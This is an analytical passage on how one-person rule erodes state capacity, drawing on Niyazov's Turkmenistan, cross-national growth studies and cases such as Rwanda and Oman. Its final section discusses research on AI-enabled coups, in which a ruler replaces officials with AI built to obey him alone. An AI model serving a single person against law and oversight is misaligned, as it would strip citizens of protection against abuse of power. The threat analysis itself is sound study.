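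That June, a Russian newspaper and an opposition website reported an outbreak of plague, and some sources claimed up to ten deaths. According to exiles, soldiers surrounded the hospital that held the patients, and officials told doctors to record food poisoning as the cause of death. The government denied that there was any plague but tightened border controls to keep disease out.

Such secrecy deceives the ruler's own administration as well as foreigners. A health ministry that forbids doctors to name a disease cannot tell which districts need vaccine, and a president who reads its reports has no reason to regret dismissing the nurses. Outside organisations produced much worse figures than the government's, several of which Rechel and McKee collected:

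| Measure | Government figure | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 14.1 | 81 (UNICEF, 2005) |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births | 16.8 (2004) | 31 (UN agencies, 2000) |
| Male life expectancy, 2004 | 66.1 years | 58.6 years (World Bank) |
| Female life expectancy, 2004 | 72.2 years | 67.1 years (World Bank) |
| People with HIV | At most 5 cases ever reported by 2004 | Up to 1,000 in 2005 (UNAIDS) |

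UNICEF's infant mortality rate is almost six times the official one. Part of the gap arises because Turkmenistan adopted the World Health Organization's definition of a live birth only in January 2007. The older Soviet definition left out some very premature babies who died within days, but these could hardly account for most of the difference. The outside figures are also estimates, and Rechel and McKee could not establish how the agencies had calculated life expectancy. The official rate is almost certainly too low, but the true one may have been some way below UNICEF's 81.

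Some health programmes still worked. Turkmenistan became the first country in Central Asia, and the fourth in the world, to achieve optimum iodine nutrition by iodising salt, and 17 of its 18 largest mills fortified their flour. It was certified polio-free in 2002. Rechel and McKee say that vaccination rates generally remained high, whereas the International Crisis Group cites a press report that corrupt officials diverted money for vaccines and that rates fell. Both may be right if coverage dropped in some places while the national average stayed high.

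Government by command probably suits programmes like these. A president can get salt iodised with one order to a few factories, and inspectors can check the result in a laboratory. International agencies also supported much of this work. A village midwife has to make her own judgements every day, and orders from Ashgabat cannot replace the training she needs to make them.

### The order to close the hospitals

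Early in 2005, Niyazov said on state television that all hospitals should be in the capital. He told local officials the same on 28 February, days after German doctors had flown in to operate on his eyes. "Why do we need such hospitals?" he asked, according to a joint protest by Human Rights Watch (2005) and other organisations. "If people are ill, they can come to Ashgabat." About 90 per cent of the population lived outside the city, in a country larger than Germany.

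RFE/RL (2005), the American-funded broadcaster, reported that Niyazov's spokesman said the plan would assure good care at a time when good doctors were scarce. Niyazov had helped cause this shortage by dismissing a third of the health workers a year earlier, and three regional medical schools had admitted their last students in 2003. He was now using the results of his earlier decisions to justify a more drastic one, and none of his officials was in a position to tell him so.

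Niyazov did not close every hospital outside Ashgabat, though many later accounts claim he did. According to Rechel and McKee, after protests from abroad, officials did not fully carry out his order to close them. The International Crisis Group found that district hospitals had shut, so their patients had to travel to regional hospitals, which stayed open but lost some specialist services. Rural clinics had one trained doctor at most. Some district hospitals may have closed because of the December 2004 decree on funding, since hospitals that had to support themselves could fail without any order to close.

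Niyazov announced the closure of most public libraries at the same time, and officials acted quickly on this order. According to the Turkmenistan Helsinki Foundation, an exile group based in Bulgaria, the city library in the northern city of Dashoguz closed in early March, along with 13 of its branches and eight libraries in the surrounding districts. Foreign organisations protested against the library closures too, but they focused on the hospitals. Completely obedient officials, human or AI, might have closed the hospitals just as quickly.

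Pressure from abroad was almost the only way to get a decree corrected. The International Crisis Group's *Repression and Regression in Turkmenistan* (2004) found that Niyazov ignored quiet diplomacy and changed a few policies only when he faced sanctions or other penalties. In 2005 he dropped a $50,000 fee for marrying a foreigner, which Human Rights Watch (2006) interpreted as an attempt to placate critics abroad. But foreigners could object only to what they heard about, and their governments had other interests. When Rechel and McKee briefed UN agencies, the European Union, Britain and the United States on their findings, junior staff were sympathetic, but the two researchers concluded that the governments cared more about gas and the war in Afghanistan.

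### Shorter schooling and void degrees

Niyazov cut compulsory schooling from ten years to nine. In 2003 he cut university courses from five years to two and required two years of work for a diploma. He also abolished the Academy of Sciences. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Niazov Takes Students Back to 'Middle Ages'* reported that teachers applauded the university reform in public, but that many privately feared it would wreak havoc.

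The Los Angeles Times article *'Rukhnamization' Gets an I for Incomplete* reports that the government dismissed about 12,000 teachers in the early 2000s. An exile group quoted by the International Crisis Group counted 1,800 schools at independence and 1,705 by 2006, while the number of pupils rose from 700,000 to one million. The average school therefore grew from about 390 pupils to nearly 590. Pupils also spent much of their time on the *Ruhnama*, Niyazov's book of reflections on Turkmen history and morals. On one history examination card, 26 of the 57 questions were about state ideology.

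Reports of the fall in university enrolment vary. The U.S. State Department cites a UNICEF figure of 40,000 students in the 1990s and 3,000 in 2004, a fall of more than 90 per cent, but the exile group found that enrolment in 2006 was one-sixth of its 1993 level. The difference may arise because 3,000 was the number admitted each year, as the *Los Angeles Times* reports, and not the total enrolled. With two-year courses, that intake would give about 6,000 students, close to one-sixth of 40,000.

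Young people who studied abroad instead could not use their degrees at home. In 2003 the education ministry ordered the dismissal of specialists who had earned foreign degrees since 1993, according to the CACI Analyst (2007). IWPR's *Turkmenistan* (2005) reported that doctors, lawyers and teachers with such degrees, mostly from Russia and other former Soviet countries, would lose their public-sector jobs that June. Niyazov was removing trained people from public jobs while shrinking the institutions that could have trained replacements.

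This kind of damage takes longer to repair than a funding cut. A new president can restore a clinic's budget within a year, but training more doctors requires qualified lecturers, and the country had stopped producing them, having awarded no master's degrees or doctorates since 1998. Even the gas industry, which funded the regime, increasingly brought in foreign technicians as the Soviet-trained generation approached retirement. A decade after Niyazov's death, Bohr (2016) still found an acute shortage of skilled staff, a degraded education system and frequent purges.

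### Berdimuhamedow's hospitals

Berdimuhamedow reversed many of the decrees he had administered as minister. He restored the tenth year of school and the five-year degree, reopened hospitals and rebuilt the medical workforce. He also spent heavily on buildings, including $56 million on an eye hospital and $47 million on a trauma centre in Ashgabat. The quick reversals suggest that the state could have run these services better under Niyazov if he had wanted it to.

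The new buildings did not have enough trained staff. In late 2008, Rechel, Sikorskaya and McKee commissioned anonymous observers inside the country after the government did not take up their offer of an independent assessment. In *Health in Turkmenistan* they report progress against the drug trade and new clinics in rural areas, but also poorly trained staff and patients who were expected to pay at least $200 under the counter to have an appendix removed. A doctor who had left the country later told RFE/RL that Ashgabat hospitals often had no one trained to use their new equipment, and that rural hospitals still had outdoor toilets and no central heating. She was one witness, but medical students and patients inside the country described similar conditions.

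Freedom House noted an increase in university places and a plan for a twelve-year school system by 2012. It also noted a chronic shortage of qualified teachers and reported that universities regularly took bribes for admission.

Berdimuhamedow, like Niyazov, made decisions personally. Sebastien Peyrouse, a Central Asia scholar writing for PONARS Eurasia in about 2018, describes a weak health ministry and a president who makes the overwhelming majority of decisions himself. He calls this "potemkinizing" the state, after the fake villages Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Patients paid for nearly everything, and many medicines rose in price by about half in 2017 after gas and oil income fell.

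The statistics also remained implausible. The government reported that maternal deaths had fallen to 4.3 per 100,000 births in 2006, lower than in the Netherlands. Activists told Peyrouse that doctors and laboratories were under pressure not to diagnose more than a set number of tuberculosis cases. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières left the country in 2009 and published a critical report on the health system the next year. According to IWPR, officials responded with a meeting that declared Turkmen health care "unique and well-organised".

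Berdimuhamedow, who succeeded Niyazov, passed the presidency to his son Serdar in March 2022 and stayed on as head of the People's Council. The government never acknowledged a case of COVID-19 during the pandemic. Reliable evidence on hospitals and schools in 2025 and 2026 is still scarce because officials control what doctors may report and few independent observers can work in the country. The new buildings exist, but outsiders cannot verify how well the staff treat patients.

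### How much the Soviet collapse explains

Health care and schools deteriorated across former Soviet Central Asia after 1991, as Moscow's subsidies ended. According to the summary in Eurasia Review's *Central Asia*, the International Crisis Group concluded in 2011 that all five countries had nearly worn out their Soviet-era schools, clinics, roads and power plants, and that the danger was greatest in Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan. Neither had a ruler like Niyazov, but both were much poorer than Turkmenistan, and Tajikistan had been through a civil war. Tajikistan had a polio outbreak in 2010, so a basic service that Turkmenistan had apparently maintained under Niyazov failed there.

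Some of Turkmenistan's poor health predated the regime, as its life expectancy and infant mortality had been among the worst in the Soviet Union. The World Health Organization estimated that women's life expectancy fell from 70 years in 1990 to 66.9 in 2002, before the dismissals of 2004, so much of that decline may have been due to the general collapse. There is no reliable data series on how the dismissals affected death rates.

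Other evidence points to Niyazov as the cause of the decline in health care. He made his deepest cuts between 2000 and 2005, about a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when gas revenue was growing. In the other Central Asian countries, Rechel and McKee found nothing like Niyazov's replacement of a third of the medical workforce with conscripts. In the estimates they used, all four of those countries had a higher life expectancy than Turkmenistan, although most had much lower incomes. The International Crisis Group put Turkmenistan's infant mortality at about the level of the Democratic Republic of Congo, formerly Mobutu's Zaire, which had roughly a fifth of Turkmenistan's income per head. The Open Society Foundations reported that McKee, at an event in New York, said Niyazov had "destroyed" Turkmenistan's medical infrastructure and contrasted this with the collapse of health systems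 elsewhere in the former Soviet Union.

Comparing Turkmenistan with its neighbours has a weakness, because some of them also had personal rulers. Islam Karimov governed Uzbekistan from before independence until his death in 2016, and IWPR's *Halting Turkmen and Uzbek Decline* describes both governments as covering up poverty, unemployment and disease. Personal rule alone therefore does not explain why Niyazov dismissed a third of Turkmenistan's medical staff. He went further than Karimov, and how far a ruler goes may depend on his character as well as on whether anyone can stop him.

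## How much capacity one-person regimes lose, and which kept theirs

Researchers comparing many countries beyond Central Asia find that one-person rule reduces state capacity on average, but the size of the loss depends heavily on which regimes they count as personalist.

### Growth under one-person rule

Most of this research is about economic growth, because records of national income cover more countries and years than records of administration. Blattman and colleagues divide regimes into democracies, personalist autocracies and institutionalised autocracies, in which a party, an army or a legislature limits the ruler. Across 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. After 31 years, the length of Mobutu's rule, an economy that grew at 2.31 per cent would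 be about a third larger than one that grew at 1.37 per cent.

These averages may reflect other differences between the countries, such as poverty or dependence on one export. The main analysis therefore compares each country with itself from 1960 to 2010. It predicts income per head from the type of regime and the country's income in the previous four years. It also includes a constant for each country, which captures lasting features such as geography, and one for each year, which captures worldwide booms and recessions. The estimated effect of personal rule comes from countries that changed regime type.

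Blattman and colleagues repeat the analysis with six measures of personalism. The table gives the estimated difference in income per head between personalist and institutionalised autocracies in the first year after a change of regime.

| Measure | What makes a regime personalist | Difference in income, per cent (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation (Gandhi and Sumner) | The ruler and his family hold many offices, and neither party nor army restrains him | −0.99 (0.34) |
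| Regime category (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) | Experts classify the whole regime as personalist or partly so | −0.64 (0.44) |
| Personalism score (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) | The ruler scores high on control of the security forces, party and appointments | +0.12 (0.34) |
| Executive constraints (Polity) | No institution limits the chief executive | +0.06 (0.28) |
| Presidentialism (V-Dem) | Courts, legislature and oversight bodies are weak | +0.23 (0.39) |
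| Veto players (Henisz) | No other branch of government can block a change of policy | −0.86 (0.31) |

An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, so only the power-consolidation and veto-player measures show a clear penalty. The regime category also shows one in most of the alternative income series that Blattman and colleagues tried. The other three measures show no clear penalty.

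The measures disagree because they classify different regimes as personalist. The correlation between any two of them, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranges from 0.12 to 0.46 and is mostly around 0.2. Measures of autocracy correlate far more closely with one another, at 0.73 to 0.92. The six measures broadly agree that Augusto Pinochet's Chile was personalist, but they disagree about China under Mao and Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Polity, a long-running data project, has no score for the Congo in the years just after independence or during the state collapse of the 1990s.

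Blattman and colleagues conclude that whenever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones account for the gap, and that institutionalised autocracies never do significantly worse than democracies. Their result on power consolidation holds when any single country is left out, and the severity of the dictatorship does not explain it.

The personalism score comes closest to the usual definition of personalism, yet it shows no penalty. It gives more weight to the ruler's control of soldiers and police, whereas the two measures that show a clear penalty record whether anyone else holds office or can block a decision. A ruler who controls the secret police but still has to get his budget past a party may do less economic harm than one like Niyazov, whose decrees met no resistance. This would explain why the measures give different results, but nobody has tested it directly.

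*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) uses data on more than 180 states going back to 1789 and finds that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist regimes and monarchies. Growth also varied more among autocracies than among democracies, so an average for personalist regimes combines some very good records with some disastrous ones.

Growth is also a poor guide to administrative decay in a country that depends on rents. Equatorial Guinea's economy grew extremely fast while its government neglected health and schools.

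### State capacity itself

Blattman and colleagues also estimate the effect on state capacity, using Hanson and Sigman's index, which runs from 0 to 1. The average is about 0.5, and countries typically differ from it by about 0.18. Autocracy lowers the index by 0.010 compared with democracy (standard error 0.002). Personalism lowers it by another 0.001 on the power-consolidation measure (standard error 0.002), an effect indistinguishable from zero. On the veto-player measure, personalism lowers it by a further 0.005, and public services are also worse.

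| Outcome | Extra effect of personalism: power consolidation | Extra effect of personalism: veto players |
|---|---|---|
| State capacity, on a scale of 0 to 1 | −0.001 (0.002) | −0.005 (0.002) |
| Tax revenue relative to GDP | −0.6% (1.5) | −2.3% (1.2) |
| Primary school enrolment | −0.6% (0.4) | −1.3% (0.4) |
| Secondary school enrolment | −0.3% (0.7) | −2.7% (0.6) |
| Child mortality | +0.10% (0.08) | +0.17% (0.06) |

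The veto-player results are weaker evidence about one-man rule than they seem. Blattman and colleagues count every autocratic year without a veto player as personalist, which is about three-quarters of all autocratic years. The measure therefore shows only whether an autocracy had at least one independent branch of government, and some regimes that a party ran collectively count as personalist.

The near-zero result on the other measure is also weaker evidence than it looks. With a standard error of 0.002, the true effect could be from about −0.005 to +0.003, so the two estimates do not contradict each other. Both estimates are also for a single year. If, for illustration, a state carried 95 per cent of any shortfall into the next year, a yearly loss of 0.005 would add up to about 0.08 after thirty years, almost half the typical difference between countries, while a yearly loss of 0.001 would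 add up to less than 0.02.

Two of the three main cases probably had almost no influence on these estimates. Equatorial Guinea has had a personal ruler since independence, and Turkmenistan had one throughout the years the data cover. The method estimates what happens when regimes change type, so if a measure counts a country as personalist in every year, the country's own constant absorbs whatever damage its rulers did.

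Blattman and colleagues ran these tests only with measures that had already shown a growth penalty, so they did not estimate the capacity loss associated with the personalism score. The capacity index also covers fewer countries than their income data, 156 rather than 175. Collapsing states are probably among those missing, which would make the average loss look smaller than it was.

Capacity may also decline in one respect and hold up in others. *How Personalist Parties Undermine State Capacity in Democracies* (Li and Wright, 2023) finds that elected leaders who control their own parties make the administration less impartial, especially when the party has a legislative majority, but do not weaken tax collection or control of territory. In Turkey, the government dismissed or detained perhaps 100,000 public employees after the failed coup of 2016. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government almost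 entirely purged the top four levels of the central bureaucracy after his victory in 2010, but public revenue did not fall significantly relative to the economy.

Li and Wright argue that every leader needs revenue and territory, but only some need impartial officials. Mobutu needed little tax revenue once he had minerals and aid, and he could lose parts of the country and still rule. This suggests that personal rule damages the courts and the civil service first, and damages the tax office only where the ruler has other income. An index combining all three would change little where the tax office survives and a lot where it doesn't. Their evidence comes from democracies, where leaders still face elections, so applying it to dictatorships is a guess.

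In *The numbers show governments that follow the law are actually stronger* (2024), Ed Dolan of the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, compares 166 countries at a single point in time. Of the 78 less democratic countries, 59 have below-average state capacity and 19 above-average. Among these 78, how far leaders follow rules accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in capacity, while how democratic a country is does not predict it. Ten autocracies, led by Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, score above average on both capacity and rule-following.

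That relationship is strong partly because of how it was measured. Dolan took both indices from the Legatum Prosperity Index, where an honest judiciary counts towards rule-following and a working bureaucracy counts towards capacity, and raters who think well of one are likely to think well of the other. Because the comparison covers a single point in time, it also cannot show whether governments become effective because their leaders follow rules, or whether leaders follow rules because they have courts and clerks able to apply them.

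Hanson and Sigman's index of state capacity for China rose sharply after Mao's death, when Deng Xiaoping introduced term limits for high officials and gave law a larger role. It dipped slightly in Xi Jinping's first years, but the series ends in 2015, too early to show much about his rule.

### Strongmen who inherit a crisis

Personal rulers often take over states that are already in crisis. Mobutu did, and Trujillo became president in 1930, as the Depression was ruining the sugar trade. A low capacity score under such a ruler may reflect the crisis that brought him to power rather than how he governed.

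Suppose a civil war lowers a country's capacity from 50 to 40 over five years. A strongman then takes over, stops the decline and keeps capacity at 40 for ten years. Average capacity is 46 in the five years before he arrives (50, 48, 46, 44 and 42) and 40 afterwards. Someone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that he caused a loss of 6 points.

The bias can also favor a new ruler, because an economy that has just collapsed often rebounds whoever is in charge. Rwanda's economy shrank by about half in 1994, the year of the genocide, and grew by about a third in 1995.

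Blattman and colleagues reduce both problems by adjusting for income over the previous four years. Their method still assumes that nothing else affects both the type of regime and income in the same year, but a civil war can affect both. They stress that cross-country results need caution for this reason. Adjusting for past income may also miss an administrative crisis, because civil servants can go unpaid for years before national income falls.

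Bizzarro's *Personalism and the economy* addresses reverse causation more directly. He matched countries whose economies had moved in parallel before a new leader took office, then compared those that got a personalist leader with those that did not. In data on 1,302 leaders from 1967 to 2015, he found no effect of personalist leaders on growth across all countries, and among autocracies he found growth up to 4 percentage points faster under them after five years. He had expected growth to be slower under personalist leaders.

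This is a preliminary conference draft marked not for citation, so the figure may change, and 4 points is implausibly large for a lasting effect. Part of it could be a rebound that the matching missed. Bizzarro also uses a different measure, which is whether a leader rose through his own money, family or fame instead of a career in a party or army. King Abdullah II of Jordan scores among the highest because he inherited his throne. The finding still weakens any claim that one-person rule always slows growth, but it is about the economy, not the state's offices.

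Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study how power gradually concentrates in a leader's hands, a process that fixed regime labels hide and that may stop short of full personalist rule. Following one regime over time would also show whether its offices decayed before or after the ruler removed the limits on his power. The three main cases already suggest different answers. In the Congo, the administration broke down first, and Mobutu rebuilt some of it before wrecking it. In Turkmenistan, the deepest cuts came after Niyazov had secured full control.

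### Four states that held up better

Some states have kept or gained capacity under strong personal rulers. Easterly and Pennings note that the press and scholars give leaders such as Deng, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Paul Kagame of Rwanda much of the credit for their countries' growth. Deng and Lee governed through strong parties, so Kagame's case is a harder test of whether personal rule erodes capacity.

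**Rwanda.** Kagame commanded the rebel army that ended the 1994 genocide and has been president since 2000. In household surveys, deaths before the age of five fell from 196 per 1,000 births in 2000 to 45 in 2019–20. Some of that fall was recovery from the genocide, but the 2019–20 rate was also below the rate of about 150 found in a 1992 survey, before the genocide. District mayors sign yearly performance contracts with the president that set targets for areas such as health insurance and school building, and those who miss them may lose their posts.

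Niyazov also dismissed officials who missed their targets, and his governors lied to him about the wheat. Rwandan officials have the same reason to lie, and scholars have disputed the government's poverty figures. The child mortality figures are harder to falsify because interviewers, with foreign technical support, collect them from mothers at home rather than from mayors.

Rwanda had an organised movement that did not depend on Kagame for its existence. Refugees in Uganda founded the Rwandan Patriotic Front in 1987, and it survived the death of its first military commander, Fred Rwigyema, in October 1990. The army and militias it defeated regrouped across the border in Mobutu's Zaire and remained a dangerous enemy. Most of the Front's leaders came from the Tutsi minority, which gave them a reason to want the majority to benefit from their rule. Donors paid for a large part of the budget,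 as they did in Zaire, but in Rwanda they could see clinics opening.

**Kenya.** The administration decayed under Daniel arap Moi, who ruled from 1978 to 2002, but far less than Zaire's did. Moi gave many posts to allies from his own Kalenjin group, especially after members of the air force attempted a coup in 1982. In the early 1990s his government paid huge subsidies for gold exports that barely existed. Roads and schools got worse, and life expectancy fell, partly because of AIDS.

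The Kenyan state still worked when Moi left office. The next government abolished primary school fees in January 2003, and enrolment rose from about 5.9 million to 7.2 million within the year. Classes were badly crowded, but the state had schools, paid teachers and a ministry able to carry out the order. Kenya had little mineral wealth, so Moi needed taxes, and tea and coffee from hundreds of thousands of small farms provided much of the country's foreign exchange. When donors froze new aid in November 1991, Moi legalised opposition parties within weeks. Mobutu had legalised them in Zaire in 1990, but he never held a multiparty election, and he had diamonds and other private income to fall back on when donors cut his aid.

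Trujillo's state in the Dominican Republic did not fall apart, despite his constant reshuffles. He inherited more state capacity than Mobutu did. The United States had controlled Dominican customs since 1905 and occupied the country from 1916 to 1924, when it built roads and trained the force that Trujillo later commanded. He had no oil or comparable rents, and his own factories needed electricity, ports and healthy workers. Turits, the historian who described the confusion in Trujillo's ministries, also argues that many peasants supported the regime because it gave them land to farm.

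Sultan Qaboos bin Said, who ruled Oman from 1970 to 2020, is the hardest case for every theory of decay to explain. He was his own prime minister and held the defence, foreign affairs and finance portfolios. He had no party, and with oil revenue he did not need an income tax. Oman had three modern schools with about 900 pupils when he took power, and more than a thousand schools by the end of his reign. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme found that Oman had improved more since 1970 than any other of the 135 countries it compared.

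Qaboos's father, Said bin Taimur, had also ruled Oman without institutions. He received oil revenue from 1967 but spent little of it on services. As a rebellion spread in the southern province of Dhofar, Qaboos overthrew him with British help in July 1970. Qaboos then sent teams to dig wells and open clinics in areas retaken from the rebels. British officers and Iranian troops helped him fight the war, which ended in the mid-1970s.

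Qaboos also found capable staff he had little reason to fear. Many of the first teachers came from Egypt and other Arab countries, and foreigners could not easily lead an uprising among Omanis. Obiang could also have used his oil money to hire teachers from abroad, but he spent it on construction.

### Testing the conditions

Scholars have proposed several conditions under which a personal ruler keeps his administration working, mainly a foreign threat, an organised party, a settled succession and a need for taxes. The cases so far allow a rough test of these.

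| Country and ruler | Foreign threat | Party the ruler did not create | Settled succession | Need for taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Administration decayed or stayed weak* | | | | |
| Zaire, Mobutu | Yes, but foreign troops met it | No | No | Less over time |
| Turkmenistan, Niyazov | No | Inherited, then hollowed out | Only on paper | Little |
| Equatorial Guinea, Obiang | Minor | No | No | Little |
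| *Administration held up better* | | | | |
| Rwanda, Kagame | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Kenya, Moi | Minor | Yes, but weak | Yes | Yes |
| Dominican Republic, Trujillo | Minor | No | No | Yes |
| Oman, Qaboos | Yes, until the mid-1970s | No | From 1996 | Little |

None of the four conditions is necessary, because each is missing from at least one of the states that kept their capacity. A foreign threat is not sufficient either. Rebels invaded Shaba from Angola in 1977 and 1978, but Moroccan, French and Belgian troops drove them out, so Mobutu never had to build an army that could. A threat seems to help an administration only when the ruler has to meet it with his own state, or when his foreign protectors want him to govern better. The British wanted this in Dhofar, where they saw clinics as part of the war.

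The need for taxes best separates the regimes that kept their capacity from those that lost it, although Oman is an exception. This fits Li and Wright's argument that leaders protect the parts of the state that bring in revenue. But the need for taxes does not protect every service, because a ruler can collect export taxes without providing midwives.

Zeng (2024), in *Party Origins, Party Infrastructural Strength, and Governance Outcomes*, finds that a ruling party's reach into society reliably improves government only when the party has certain origins, notably in mass mobilisation. This would explain why Mobutu's party did nothing for the clinics, while the Rwandan front, which had fought its way to power, could staff a government. It does not explain the Dominican Republic or Oman.

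Settled succession is the hardest condition to judge. It may give officials a reason to invest in a state that will outlast the ruler, but it may also result from having a state that works. Qaboos issued his succession law after 25 years of building schools and ministries, so the law cannot have caused them.

Seven cases chosen because their histories are well known can show that a condition is not necessary, but they cannot show what caused the better outcomes. Still, in each of the four states that held up, someone with power benefited from government offices that worked. In Kenya it was donors and farmers, and in the Dominican Republic it was Trujillo himself, who owned the factories. Of the four, Oman depended most on the ruler's own choice, because his father faced the same rebellion and responded differently.

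### After the ruler has gone

Personalist regimes rarely change type. On the power-consolidation measure, a country with a personalist regime still had one the next year about 95 per cent of the time. Blattman and colleagues count 90 departures from the category, 56 to democracy and 34 to institutionalised autocracy. On the V-Dem measure of presidentialism, only 6 of 66 departures led to democracy, and on the personalism score 15 of 62 did.

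These counts disagree for the same reason as the growth estimates. A country can also leave the category while keeping its ruler, if its score drops just below the cut-off. When one personal ruler replaces another, as Obiang replaced Macías and Berdimuhamedow replaced Niyazov, the regime stays in the category, so the change does not appear in the counts. Geddes and her colleagues argue that the more personalist a dictatorship is, the less likely it is to give way to democracy when it ends, and the three main cases fit this pattern.

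In analyses that control for leadership changes, income per head is roughly 1 per cent lower in the years when they happen. This figure covers every type of regime, and the downturn may be a cause of the change of leader or a result of it.

What happens after a ruler dies or leaves office depends partly on whether anyone else has the authority to choose a successor. When Qaboos of Oman died in January 2020, the ruling family opened the letter in which he had named his cousin Haitham, who took the oath the next day. Moi of Kenya obeyed a term limit in 2002, and his chosen successor lost the election. In Turkmenistan the constitution made the speaker of parliament acting president, but prosecutors opened a case against him on the day Niyazov's death became public, and Berdimuhamedow took the post. That handover was also quick and peaceful, because the security services had already agreed on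 a successor, but it left the president's powers unchanged.

The Dominican Republic had a functioning administration but no accepted way to replace Trujillo. After assassins shot him in May 1961, his family held on to power until November. In 1963 the army overthrew the first freely elected president, Juan Bosch, seven months into his term. A civil war followed in 1965, and the United States sent more than 20,000 troops. In 1966 Joaquín Balaguer, Trujillo's last figurehead president, won the election and governed for twelve years. The state had meanwhile taken over the Trujillo family's companies, which gave later governments thousands of jobs to hand out.

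The Congo had neither a working administration nor an accepted succession. Kabila, who replaced Mobutu in May 1997, fell out with his Rwandan and Ugandan backers, and a second war broke out in August 1998 that drew in troops from several neighbouring countries. One of his bodyguards killed him in January 2001, and his son Joseph ruled until 2019. Officially, parents kept paying primary teachers until September 2019, when the government promised to pay them itself. The Congo last completed a census in 1984, under Mobutu.

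## Could AI give one ruler officials who are both able and loyal?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could free a ruler from depending on people who might turn against him. The report was published by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI.

### An administration that obeys one person

Even a dictator needs soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through society. People's reluctance to follow illegal or cruel orders has often limited what leaders could do. According to Forethought, AI that worked better than human experts would remove this limit, because a leader could replace his staff with systems that have singular loyalty, meaning they are built to obey him alone. He might start with clerks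 and soldiers and eventually replace his closest allies.

In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power to a more democratic one. The soldiers had the guns, but they could not run the country without other people's help. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let such a government replace the people who refuse to help. A leader would also have less need for an ideology to hold his supporters together.

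No sultanistic ruler has quite had the "purely personal instruments" that Weber described. Macías appointed relatives, and one of them overthrew him. Mobutu's governors wanted to protect their careers, and his soldiers had to feed their families. AI officials loyal only to the ruler would have no relatives, savings or careers of their own, so they would fit Weber's phrase much better than the kinsmen, slaves and favourites he had in mind.

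Forethought focuses mainly on coups in democracies, where it expects public pressure to make government AI follow the law. It describes three ways this pressure could fail. A popular president could insist that the systems put his directives first. Engineers could find it hard to specify what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about the law. A government at war could rush systems into use before anyone had checked whom they would obey.

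A personalist ruler would face fewer of these obstacles. Niyazov's People's Council, for example, would have been very unlikely to insist on an AI that could refuse his orders. The argument therefore applies more easily to a ruler like him, if he can get the systems, than to an elected president. It also depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was in April 2025, when the three researchers published the argument, and on governments putting such systems in charge of their work.

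### What it would do to each cause of decay

If such systems existed, they would change the ruler's choice between ability and loyalty. In the earlier example, he preferred a mediocre official who yielded 60 to an able one who yielded 100 if losing power would cost him more than 390. Now suppose both are AI officials and each betrays him with the same probability, p. If losing power costs him L, the able one is worth 100(1 − p) − pL and the mediocre one 60(1 − p) − pL. The able one is better by 40(1 − p), whatever the value of L.

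The ruler therefore picks the able official, however much he fears betrayal. The AI officials need not be perfectly loyal, as long as the abler ones are no more likely to betray him. If each had a one in five chance of betraying him, he would still prefer the able one, by 32.

Ability makes human officials less loyal, either because able people can see when a plot will succeed or because a successor will want to employ them. An AI official without ambitions would not care about a post under the next ruler, but its usefulness to a successor could still make the present ruler less safe. Mobutu's followers had reason to defend him because they expected to lose their positions if he fell, whereas an AI administration might work equally well for whoever gained control of it.

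AI would also give a ruler less reason to purge his officials. An AI official would have no clients in the district and no relatives to appoint, so it could hardly build a following. If the ruler replaced it, its successor could start with the full case files, so a three-year programme to train nurses might survive a change of minister.

AI officials would make purges easier rather than end them. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that dismissing and replacing tens of thousands of civil servants is a huge undertaking, while changing the rules an AI follows is simple. It describes the number and continuity of officials as ballast that resists sudden change. With AI officials, a single instruction could make a welfare programme favour one group and disadvantage another. Changing instructions instead of staff would avoid the loss of skills that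 purges cause, but it would also remove the delays that sometimes protect the public from a bad decree.

A ruler could also check reports without setting up rival agencies, which have reasons to withhold information, such as protecting their budgets. He could give the same files to two AI systems, which would not have that motive, and compare their answers. This fails if both are copies of one model, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. Models from different developers would work better, though they would bring back some of the duplication of rival agencies.

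Zaire's unpaid clerks and soldiers took bribes to feed their families, and their petty extortion drove people away from the state. An AI official would have no family to feed and could record every fee it charged, which would prevent much of this extortion. But Mobutu could stop paying his officials and still have some kind of administration, whereas AI officials would soon stop working if a ruler stopped paying for computing and electricity. A ruler who relied on them would therefore have to keep part of his administrative budget intact, which rulers with human officials never had to do.

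AI might help most with the kind of skills shortage that Macías and Niyazov left behind. Forethought expects advanced AI to have wider and deeper expertise than any person, and to run in very large numbers at all hours. With such AI, Obiang could in principle have had a competent audit office in 1980 instead of waiting for a generation of students.

### How much of an official's work AI can do

The length of the tasks that AI can finish alone has grown quickly. METR, which measures this, estimated in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. These are mainly software tasks with results that a tester can check, and a pension office would need a far higher success rate.

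Suppose that deciding a pension claim takes 20 steps and that an AI official gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. It would then get all 20 right in about 82 per cent of claims, so an office that decides 50,000 claims a year would make mistakes in about 9,100 of them. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, the figure falls to about 1,000. Human clerks in a decayed ministry may make mistakes in more than 9,100, so even the less accurate AI could be an improvement. But different clerks make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in a shared model can affect every district at once.

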